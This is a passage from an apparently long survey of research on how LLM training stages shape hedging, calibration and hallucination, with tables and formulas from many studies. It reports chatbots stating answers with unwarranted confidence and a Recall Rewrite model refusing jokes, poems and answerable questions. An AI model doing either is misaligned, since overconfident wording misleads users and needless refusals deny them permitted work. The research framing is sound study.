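Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the wording of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They asked 284 multiple-choice exam questions in 49 ways and searched the answers for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of doubt, such as "I think". With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained either. When the prompt asked the chatbots to say how certain they were, about 65% did. Across these and similar prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% doubt. The answers that expressed certainty were wrong less often (47%) than those that expressed doubt (68%).

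The researchers also showed 25 people only the opening of an answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and almost as often when the opening was bare, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A contractor can therefore teach a confident tone without writing "clearly", since "Vincristine damages the kidneys" sounds about as sure to most readers.

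Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the confidence by comparing three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one with SFT, and one with preference training as well. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the third expressed certainty more often. This suggests that the confidence comes from preference training, but the comparison covers only three models, and OpenAI has not published their training data, so they may differ in other ways. The researchers also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions, but the chat versions had both SFT and preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

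They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and expressions of doubt scored −1.86. By the usual formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain openings and expressions of doubt predicts that a rater would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time.

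The ratings behind the reward model show a much weaker preference. In four datasets used to train it, 4.47% of the chosen texts expressed doubt, compared with 5.02% of the rejected ones. A text that expressed doubt was chosen about 47% of the time, and a text that expressed certainty 48% of the time. The raters apparently disliked both hedging and emphasis slightly, while the reward model penalized hedging severely. Part of the difference may come from the test, since an opening without an answer is an odd thing to score. But if reward models exaggerate small preferences this way, raters who only slightly dislike hedging could produce a chatbot that almost never hedges.

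### Changing the hedges and keeping the answers

In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT supplied both the facts and the tone of the training answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed only the tone. They had a chatbot answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times and measured how much the answers agreed. Another model then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "possible" for agreement of about 50% and "very likely" for 80–90%. They fine-tuned the chatbot on its own hedged answers, so the training data contained no outside facts.

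They scored each claim by how closely its wording matched the chatbot's own confidence:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Here $C$ is the share of the chatbot's other answers that do not contradict the claim, and $D$ is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. If the chatbot names the nerves in half of its attempts and states flatly that vincristine damages the nerves, then $C = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and the score is 0.5. With "possibly", $D$ is about 0.5 and the score is close to 1. The final figure gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a chatbot that never hedges scores about 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random. These are the results for OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters:

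| Test | Original chatbot | Original, asked to express uncertainty | After fine-tuning on hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, the source of the training questions | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The original chatbot did hardly better than one that never hedges. After fine-tuning, it matched its wording to its confidence almost as well on the two tests it had not trained on as on the one it had, which suggests that it had learned to use an internal sign of its uncertainty. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three tests.

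The method trains the chatbot to express as much confidence as it has, whether or not its answer is true. If it blamed the kidneys in every attempt, it would learn to call that certain. As with abstentions, a contractor's honest hedges would match the chatbot's confidence only some of the time.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes similar fine-tuning and gives an example in which the content changed too. When asked which of the dancers on a 1990s comedy show stayed for five seasons, the original model named Rosie Perez without hedging, while the fine-tuned model answered that it was "likely" Deidre Lang. One example proves little, but it gives developers a reason to measure accuracy whenever they train a model to hedge.

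### Pretraining, demonstrations or ratings

The confident tone could come from the pretraining text, the demonstrations or the preference ratings. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot shows only how much all of post-training changed. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made this comparison for three pairs of models by asking each one for the probability that its answer was right. The averages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were:

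| Test | Base model: accuracy | Base model: stated confidence | Chatbot: accuracy | Chatbot: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82% | 49% | 82% | 90% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64% | 48% | 68% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% | 47% | 76% | 91% |

Post-training nearly doubled the stated confidence, while accuracy rose by 5 points at most. But stated confidence hardly varied with the difficulty of the test before or after post-training, so post-training seems to have raised a number that was already uninformative. The Qwen chatbot in the same study remained underconfident on all three tests, so post-training does not always produce overconfidence.

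Some of the confident tone probably comes from pretraining, since the LLaMA base model already sounded authoritative in 57% of its answers. But base models are hard to assess. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that base models used far fewer expressions of confidence than chatbots, perhaps because they are bad at following requests to include them.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace a model's stated confidence to particular training texts. For each answer, they retrieved ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then estimated how strongly each text influenced the probability the model gave. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the texts matched to the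 question and answer had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons, so the model may partly have been imitating how people talk about confidence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 59%.

Preference training and reinforcement learning rarely moved a model across the 50% mark, and Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may determine which side a model falls on. But the earliest versions they tested had already been through SFT, which could be the cause instead. They also did not retrain any model without the texts in question, so the influence of those texts is still an estimate.

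In experiments on demonstrations, Gudibande and colleagues changed a model's SFT data to make it sound more certain, and Eikema and colleagues used SFT to make others hedge more. The chatbots in the second experiment had already been through preference training, so SFT can override a tone learned from ratings. Neither experiment used demonstrations written by people, so neither shows what tone the early chatbots learned from contractors' answers.

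Comparing models trained on the same demonstrations is the easiest way to isolate the effect of preference training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares two pairs of released models this way. The models' stated confidence varied widely after SFT but was mostly high after preference training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that three small models became more or less overconfident when only the scoring of right and wrong answers in reinforcement learning changed. Models' probabilities may follow a similar pattern. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more errors with a very high probability after each stage of Tülu 3's training, including SFT.

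These comparisons make ratings the best-supported explanation for emphatic certainty in chatbots with preference training. They provide less evidence about the source of plain statements, which readers trust almost as much. The GPT-3 model with SFT expressed doubt more often than certainty, but that comparison does not show how many of its answers contained neither. If contractors simply stated their answers, as most people do when writing them down, the model could have learned to leave out hedges before any rater saw its work.

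Researchers could settle this by having contractors write answers inside and outside their fields, then preparing a plain and a hedged version of each answer. They would fine-tune copies of one base model on the different sets and give every copy the same preference training. Measuring tone and accuracy after each stage would show how much of the contractors' manner survives. A simpler step would be to compare the stated confidence of models after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026) still described that as future work.

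## Hallucination and calibration in released models at each training stage

If demonstrations are the main cause of unfounded confidence, SFT should make a base model more overconfident and more likely to make false statements. Later training should reduce both problems, because preference training and reinforcement learning can penalise wrong answers, which SFT cannot do. Researchers have tested several models after each stage, so both predictions can be checked.

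### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence against the theory that SFT encourages hallucination comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared GPT-3 with versions trained with SFT alone and with InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Contractors marked answers that contained made-up information. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The SFT models did better than both, as a reader of Goldberg's note pointed out. Schulman, who later argued for the theory, was a co-author of the paper.

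However, the contractors counted made-up information only in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg considered SFT very effective for these tasks, so the result does not contradict that version of the theory.

The training data may also have favoured the SFT models on this measure. About 27% of the SFT prompts were of this kind, compared with 19% of the prompts behind the reward model. The contractors' demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens on prompts they wrote themselves, and a model that answers briefly has less room to add things. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on rankings that put helpfulness first could favour a detail that looks useful but is not in the source text.

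The 2022 figure combines models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Another reader replied that, when the results are split by size, only the 175-billion-parameter SFT model hallucinated less than its reinforcement learning counterpart, and by a small margin. The finding still holds for the largest model, which is the most relevant one.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, where the prompt does not contain the answer. Specially trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. These are the results for the largest models:

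| Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| After SFT | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| With reinforcement learning | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| With reinforcement learning and extra pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 29% | 2% | 69% |

False answers became less common after SFT, contrary to the first prediction, and even less common after reinforcement learning, as the second predicted. But SFT achieved this mostly through noncommittal answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 2 points. The smallest SFT model gave almost as many false answers as the GPT-3 model of the same size. Because TruthfulQA focuses on popular misconceptions, it is a weak test of whether a model makes up an answer when it has none.

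The rows do not quite form a sequence either. The SFT models in the comparison made 16 passes through the demonstrations, but the researchers started reinforcement learning from separate models that had made only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. Part of the difference between the SFT and reinforcement learning rows may therefore come from lighter SFT, since long SFT on unknown facts lowered accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

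### Biographies written by OLMo 3

More recently, Becker and colleagues compared the public versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after SFT, after direct preference optimization and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. They asked each version to write biographies of 500 people from stored knowledge. An automatic system split each biography into claims and checked them against the person's Wikipedia page. A biography's score is the share of its claims that the page supports, and a refusal counts as fully supported.

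The researchers also fine-tuned the base model themselves on OpenAssistant 1:

| Version of OLMo 3 | Refusals out of 500 | Average score | Average score of the biographies it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| After preference training | 200 | 66.3 | 43.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 72.4 | 49.1 |
| Base model with SFT on OpenAssistant 1 | 3 | 35.2 | 34.8 |

The last column follows from the other two. If a model refuses $r$ of the 500 requests and the biographies it writes score $s$ on average, then

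$$\text{average score} = \frac{100\,r + (500-r)\,s}{500}$$

A model that refused every request would score 100. If the final version had refused 229 requests but written the other biographies no more accurately than the SFT version, its score would still have risen to about 64. Refusals account for roughly 29 of the 38 points gained since SFT. Some of the rest may come from selection, because the people the model still wrote about were probably better known.

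Refusing is better than writing a biography that would have been mostly false. Based on the published percentages, the SFT version made about 10,500 claims that the checker rejected, and the final version made about 4,500. The number of supported claims hardly changed, from 4,638 to 4,860. But the biographies that users did receive contained nearly as many rejected claims as before, with about 21 each after SFT, 21 after preference training and 17 after reinforcement learning. The number of supported claims in each biography rose from about 9 to 18.

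A second test covered 500 people, places, products and other things, and the later stages made little difference on it. The score rose only from 75.6 after SFT to 76.5 and then 78.4, and refusals rose from 7 to 25 and then 29. OLMo 3 was already right about most of these subjects after SFT. It therefore learned to refuse often only where most of its claims were false, as it should if it can recognise what it doesn't know.

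OLMo 3 may instead have learned to be careful with questions about people. Goldberg gave "never answer questions about people" as an example of a rule that SFT could teach, and called such rules a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. OLMo 3 did not follow a rule that simple, because it still wrote more than half of the biographies. Checking whether it refused mainly when asked about people the SFT version had got wrong would help decide between the two explanations.

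These results fit the second prediction well. Two different sets of SFT data, one of them written by volunteers, produced models that almost never abstained, and preference training sharply increased abstention. The results don't test the first prediction, because the comparison leaves out the base model's own biographies. OLMo 3 might have invented just as much before any SFT.

Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters shows a similar contrast. The official chatbot refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies, and the checker found support for 60.5% of its claims. When Becker and colleagues trained the corresponding base model on OpenAssistant 1 alone, it refused 4, and the checker found support for 36.0%. They warn that the official model was also trained on different and much more data. Both official chatbots decline nearly half of these requests, and 40% to 48% of the claims in the biographies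 they do write fail the check. Larger models would presumably do better.

### Probabilities before and after SFT

A model that abstains more often can still be overconfident when it answers. Researchers usually summarise this as the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

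Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 65% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The error is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

In the classic example, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, while the post-trained model's were overconfident. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same change in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Proskurina and colleagues, by contrast, found the Llama 3.1 8B base model underconfident when it had to state its confidence. Neither comparison of probabilities shows which post-training stage caused the overconfidence.

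Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect SFT to damage calibration less than later stages do. They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Training on the usual loss should make this confidence match accuracy, for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated, if the model can predict from the question alone how it is likely to answer. Pretraining and SFT both use this loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not.

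Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many chatbots were overconfident. To separate the effects of the training stages, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with SFT were both better calibrated than the version with SFT and direct preference optimization, which was clearly miscalibrated.

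The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA. Their measure also does not account for how confidently an answer is worded.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data, starting from a Qwen 3 chatbot with 4 billion parameters. It reports good calibration after further SFT and worse calibration after direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning. However, for quiz questions and school mathematics, the rejected answer in each preference pair was empty. Such pairs teach a model to prefer any answer to none, so they test preference training more harshly than pairs of real answers would.

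Huang and colleagues found more damage from SFT. They put 22,267 factual questions to the version of Tülu 3 based on Llama 3.1 8B after each stage and counted answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Stage | Right answers above 95% | Wrong answers above 95% | Share of answers above 95% that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
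| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Highly confident errors quadrupled after SFT, but highly confident correct answers doubled, so the share of errors among highly confident answers only doubled. SFT accounts for a little under half of the total increase in that share. The first prediction therefore holds here, but the second fails because later training increased the share further.

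There is reason to be cautious about the exact figures. An answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of about 0.86, so an average of 95% per word is not a 95% chance that the answer is right. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The Llama 3.1 base model makes 38 highly confident errors on the 22,267 questions in one table and 63 in another. Accuracy falls after post-training in one table and rises in another. The direction of the change after preference training matches Nakkiran and colleagues' result, but the size of the SFT effect is less certain.

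Huang and colleagues found a much smaller change after SFT for Mistral 7B. The SFT version wrote whole sentences, whose filler words lowered the average probability, and only 13 of its errors passed the 95% threshold. At an 80% threshold, the share of questions with a confident error rose from 6.0% in the base model to 6.6% after SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar result for models of the same family. How much SFT damages calibration may therefore depend on the training data and the style of answer it teaches.

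### Different measures of confidence

The stages can even rank in the opposite order if researchers measure confidence differently. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured the calibration error of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA in several ways:

| Measure of confidence | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
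| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The model's probabilities became less well calibrated at each stage after the base model, while its stated confidence became better calibrated. The results for stated confidence, which is closer to what users see, fit the second prediction, but the results for probabilities contradict it.

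Agreement among repeated answers also improved after preference training, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training made a similar measure worse in Mistral 7B. Tan and colleagues rescaled the spread of the answers to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of the most common answer, which is directly comparable with accuracy.

A model's calibration error can fall without the model becoming less confident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes further reinforcement learning on the OLMo 2 chatbot, using questions that require several facts. When the score depended only on whether the answer was right, accuracy rose from 16% to 62% and the calibration error fell from 0.79 to 0.38. For a model that is always overconfident, the error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The figures therefore imply an average confidence of about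 95% before training and nearly 100% after it, so the error fell because the model was right more often. On other kinds of question, where accuracy rose by only 3 points, the error stayed at 0.48.

When the score also rewarded confidence that matched the result, the model was about as accurate on the training task, but its calibration error fell to 0.09 on that task and to 0.20 on other questions. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce overconfidence or leave it in place, depending on what it rewards, much as the earlier calculation with penalties for wrong answers implies.

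There is also evidence that post-training hides a model's uncertainty more than it destroys it. Tan and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 chatbot's answers to its base model and used the base model's probabilities as the measure of confidence. The calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.21 to 0.03. Training a simple linear map from the chatbot's internal activity to the base model's gave nearly the same error, also about 0.03. On Natural Questions, however, the base model's probabilities gave an error of 0.23, so they are not a reliable measure of confidence for every kind of question.

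### What changes from one stage to the next

The training stages differ in their data as well as their method. *OLMo-Detect* reports that SFT in the OLMo 2 recipe uses 939,344 prompts with full answers, while the later stages use other kinds of data. If a model abstains more after preference training, the cause could be the method or a larger number of examples in which the preferred answer was an abstention. Most SFT answers in recent recipes come from other models, so OLMo and Tülu 3 provide little evidence about contractors who have not mastered their subject.

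Each stage also builds on the one before. Preference training might make probabilities more extreme from any starting point, or only because SFT has already narrowed the range of likely answers. To find out, researchers would have to apply preference training directly to a base model, and few released models allow that comparison.

A difference in prompt format can look like an effect of training. Huang and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples and gave chatbots their usual chat format. An earlier Llama chatbot, Llama 3 8B, made 637 highly confident errors in its chat format and 108 with a plain question, compared with 18 for the base model. Removing the chat format thus eliminated most of the apparent increase for Llama 3 and about half of it for Mistral 7B. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the model itself, but their Llama 3 results suggest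 otherwise.

An improvement in later stages is also weak evidence of where a fault came from. Preference training taught OLMo 3 to decline requests for biographies that it had previously invented, and could have done so whether the model learned to invent them from demonstrations or, as Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows, from pretraining.

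## Trials of methods that reduce the harm

If an oncologist answers the vincristine prompt, the writer knows the subject, but the gap between what the writer knows and what the model knows may widen. Most published trials address this gap. They fit the demonstrations to what one particular base model knows, or teach the model to decline to answer. Other methods, such as self-distillation, attention-only training, rewards for abstaining and REALM, keep the demonstrations and change the training.

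### Training on the model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tested what happens when the writer looks things up. They had Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters write biographies of 500 people from memory, then write them again with retrieved documents in the prompt. They trained copies of the model on the results, without the documents, and tested them on 183 people:

| Model | Correct share of claims | False claims per biography |
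|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Preference training towards the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Preference training towards biographies written with documents | 23.5% | 34.9 |

The documents made the training answers more accurate, but the models trained on those answers became less accurate. The difference after supervised fine-tuning is only 2 points and could be due to chance, but the fall after preference training is much too large to be. A contractor who copies facts from a leaflet that the model never sees creates the same kind of training data.

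FLAME therefore excludes outside facts from the demonstrations. A model sorts the prompts into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that do not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Developers keep the human answers to the prompts that do not need facts. For each prompt that does, they show the base model five similar prompts with human answers and train it on the answer it then writes.

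Lin and colleagues tested FLAME on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant. After supervised fine-tuning on the human answers, the model's biographies contained an average of 21.1 correct claims and 26.8 false ones. With FLAME, they contained 19.9 correct and 19.5 false, and a judge model rated the answers to general prompts about as highly as those from the model trained on human answers. Adding preference pairs chosen for accuracy also helped. The final model got 47.9% of its claims right, compared with 42.3% after the standard version of both stages.

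Becker and colleagues found no gain when they applied the SFT half of FLAME to Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. The model's size may explain the difference, since smaller models produce more falsehoods in their own answers and FLAME trains on these falsehoods as if they were things the model knew. To filter them out, Becker and colleagues designed Evidence Rewrite, which checks each claim in the model's answer against Wikipedia and has another model write a new answer from the claims that pass. It did better than FLAME, but it needs an outside source for every claim and still discards whatever the human writer knew.

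### Removing claims that the model finds unlikely

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human answer and cut only the unfamiliar claims. Their method, UNIT, looks at the words that the base model considers likely at each point of a claim. Another model sorts these alternatives into those that would mean the same as the original word, those that would contradict it and those that would change the subject. The uncertainty $u$ of a claim is then

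$$c(\text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradicts})}, \qquad u(\text{claim}) = 1 - \prod_{\text{words}} c(\text{word})$$

Suppose that after "Vincristine can damage the" a model assigns 40% probability to "nerves" and its synonyms, 40% to other organs and 20% to words that would start a different thought. Then $c = 0.5$ for "nerves". If $c = 1$ for the other words in the claim, the uncertainty of the claim is also 0.5. The calculation leaves out the 20%, so unexpected wording does not make a fact look unfamiliar.

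UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all the claims in a training set, and a language model joins the remaining ones into new answers. Wu and colleagues tested it on long human-written answers in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained on the LIMA demonstrations, ignoring whether it was true. These are the results for biographies:

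| Base model | Correct share of claims, original answers | After the cuts | Informativeness, original answers | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 39.7% |

Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and training data that the researchers tried. However, the threshold is relative, so UNIT would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model had already learned every claim in the training set. Developers have no obvious way to tell how much to remove.

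A second version of UNIT keeps the answers unchanged and adds a list of the claims that the model is uncertain about. The trained models learned to write such lists, but the lists were poor at identifying false claims, scoring between 49% and 55% on a scale where 50% is chance. A score of 54% could mean that a model flagged 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones. Even with the best possible threshold, the scores would have been only 57% to 66%, because a model can be confident in false claims and uncertain about true ones.

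### One claim through Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues doubted that word probabilities were a good test of knowledge, since they depend on phrasing. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, instead uses the repeated questioning with which they measured how many of the claims in OpenAssistant a base model knew. One OpenAssistant prompt asked what dark matter is, and the volunteer's answer included the claim that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. The method handled that claim as follows:

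1. GPT-5 mini split the answer into single claims and marked those that require stored knowledge.
2. For the 85% claim, it wrote five questions that asked for the figure without revealing it.
3. The base model answered each question twice. All ten answers gave 27%.
4. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer implied the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. All ten contradicted it.
5. At least two of the questions had to produce a supporting answer, and none did, so GPT-5 mini deleted the sentence and kept the rest of the answer.

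The volunteer was right, and the base model had given a different quantity, dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite is designed to remove true claims like this one, and by the same logic it keeps a false claim that the writer and the model share. For example, if both wrongly list kidney damage as an effect of vincristine, ten answers about kidneys would count as proof of knowledge. Recall Rewrite cannot catch that error, though Evidence Rewrite might.

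The method also misclassifies some claims. Another volunteer wrote that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave that year in nine of its ten answers, but every question also asked for the city. The model named a wrong city in three answers, one more than the method allows, so the method removed the claim. About 19% of the claims it removed had no contradicting answer.

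When too little of an answer remains, the rewriter replaces it with a refusal. This happened to 302 of 3,467 answers, including seven from which the method had removed nothing.

### Accuracy and abstention

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 on each version of the OpenAssistant answers and requested the same 500 biographies as in their tests of OLMo 3. The score again counts a refusal as fully supported:

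| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Almost all of Recall Rewrite's gain comes from declining requests. Both models wrote biographies of 248 of the people. In these, the average number of supported claims fell from 14.7 with the standard model to 10.3 with Recall Rewrite, and the average number of rejected claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0, so the supported share rose only from 49% to 56%. A model that gave the standard model's biographies unchanged, but declined the 252 requests that Recall Rewrite declined, would score roughly 74.

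Recall Rewrite declined the right requests, though. Of the people it declined to write about, only one had a mostly correct biography from the standard model. The published averages imply that the standard model's biographies of these people contained about 6 supported claims and 21 rejected ones each. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision.

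UNIT looks better when judged by the number of claims instead of by scores. Compared with the original answers, it produced about 2,900 fewer rejected claims and 18 fewer supported ones. Recall Rewrite produced about 7,000 fewer rejected claims and 2,500 fewer supported ones. UNIT may be the better choice for a developer who wants a chatbot that answers questions, while Recall Rewrite suits uses in which a false answer does much more harm than no answer.

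Refusals can also do harm. In a second test, on a wider range of subjects, the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, although all 21 claims in the standard model's answer were correct. In a test that mixed real concepts with invented ones, it declined 66% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for the standard model. It also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, compared with about 12% for the standard model.

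Some refusals were unrelated to knowledge. In the training data, the rewriter had refused a request for a funny joke, and the trained model then refused requests for jokes, poems and riddles. These refusals account for all of its lower score on following instructions. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell by less than a point.

Recall Rewrite raised the biography score of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters from 35.2 to 56.6, with 120 refusals. The official chatbot, which had been through all the later training stages, scored 72.4. Nobody has yet applied those stages to a model trained on rewritten answers, so it is unclear whether the gains would combine.

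### Why half the unknown claims did nearly all the damage

To check that knowledge was responsible, Becker and colleagues trained three more models with the same prompts, the same number of answers (1,777) and the same number of refusals (302). They varied only the share of factual claims in the answers that the base model knew:

| Known share of factual claims | Refusals out of 500 | Biography score | Average score of the biographies it wrote |
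|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 69.9 | 47.4 |
| 50% | 13 | 38.7 | 37.1 |
| 0% | 4 | 38.4 | 37.9 |

The last column again leaves out refusals. The model with half its claims unknown (middle row) did as badly as the one trained only on unknown claims, mainly because it had almost stopped refusing to answer. If the harm grew steadily with the number of unknown claims, the middle row would be about halfway between the others.

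A likely reason is that the researchers balanced known and unknown claims within each answer, so at 50% every answer with factual claims contained equal numbers of each. In the first training set, the model could learn to answer when it knew and decline when it did not. In the second, nearly every answer already broke that rule, so moving from 50% to 0% could add few violations. If so, a few unknown facts scattered over many answers might do more damage than the same number concentrated in a few answers.

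Contractors' data falls between the first two rows, with about 79% of the factual claims in OpenAssistant known to this model. Testing a training set with 90% known claims, or one with all the unknown claims in a tenth of the answers, would show where abstention stops working. The existing comparison covers one base model and one collection of answers. The answers with unknown claims were also shorter, because the model knew most of what the volunteers had written.

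The number of refusals in the training data also affects the results. With 100 refusals instead of 302, the ordinary Recall Rewrite model declined 66 biographies instead of 252 and scored 49.7 instead of 76.4. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious the chatbot is, but has to choose the level.

Using GPT-5 mini for the whole collection cost $44, or a little over a cent per answer. At that rate a million demonstrations would cost about $13,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But the base model would also have to answer more than 100 million questions, and the developer would have to repeat the work for every new base model, because each contains different knowledge. The researchers consider the present method too expensive for large training sets and have not tested it on coding, reasoning or long conversations.

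### Teaching a model to decline

Abstention can also be the main aim of the training. In *R-Tuning*, Hanning Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They kept the correct answer in the training data either way, but added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant that sorts the questions without using correct answers, they asked each question ten times and treated the half with the most varied answers as uncertain.

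After R-Tuning, the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters declined 96% to 98% of the unanswerable questions in three collections, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that doubted everything would do well on these collections, so Hanning Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam subjects absent from training, R-Tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on this measure from 67.4 to 77.4, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score on one test of facts from 78.1 to 74.6.

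R-Tuning keeps the correct answers, so it still trains the model to produce facts it has not learned, though with a warning attached. The labels can also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes which facts a model retrieves. Afterwards, the model may be able to answer a question that was marked "unsure" before training.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes using a similar method to train a widely used chatbot. The developers took passages from the pretraining text and had the model write a factual question about each one. The model then answered the question several times without the passage. The developers also used Llama 3 to score the answers for correctness against the passage and for informativeness. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, the developers trained the model to refuse the question.

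Contractors do not need to know the answer, because the passage contains it. But every question is about something in the pretraining data, so the method mostly identifies facts that the model was trained on but cannot reproduce. It also leaves contractors' answers to other prompts unchanged. The report provides good evidence that the method is practical at scale but little evidence of how well it works, because it does not measure the effect of this step separately.

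A later method, *Know the Unknown* (2025), trains a model in two stages for questions about a supplied text. The first stage teaches the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, and the second reinforces its ability to follow instructions. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters improved by up to 34.7% on questions whose answers it could not know. The second stage is a sensible precaution, because the Recall Rewrite model refused requests for jokes and poems.

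### Softer training on doubtful words

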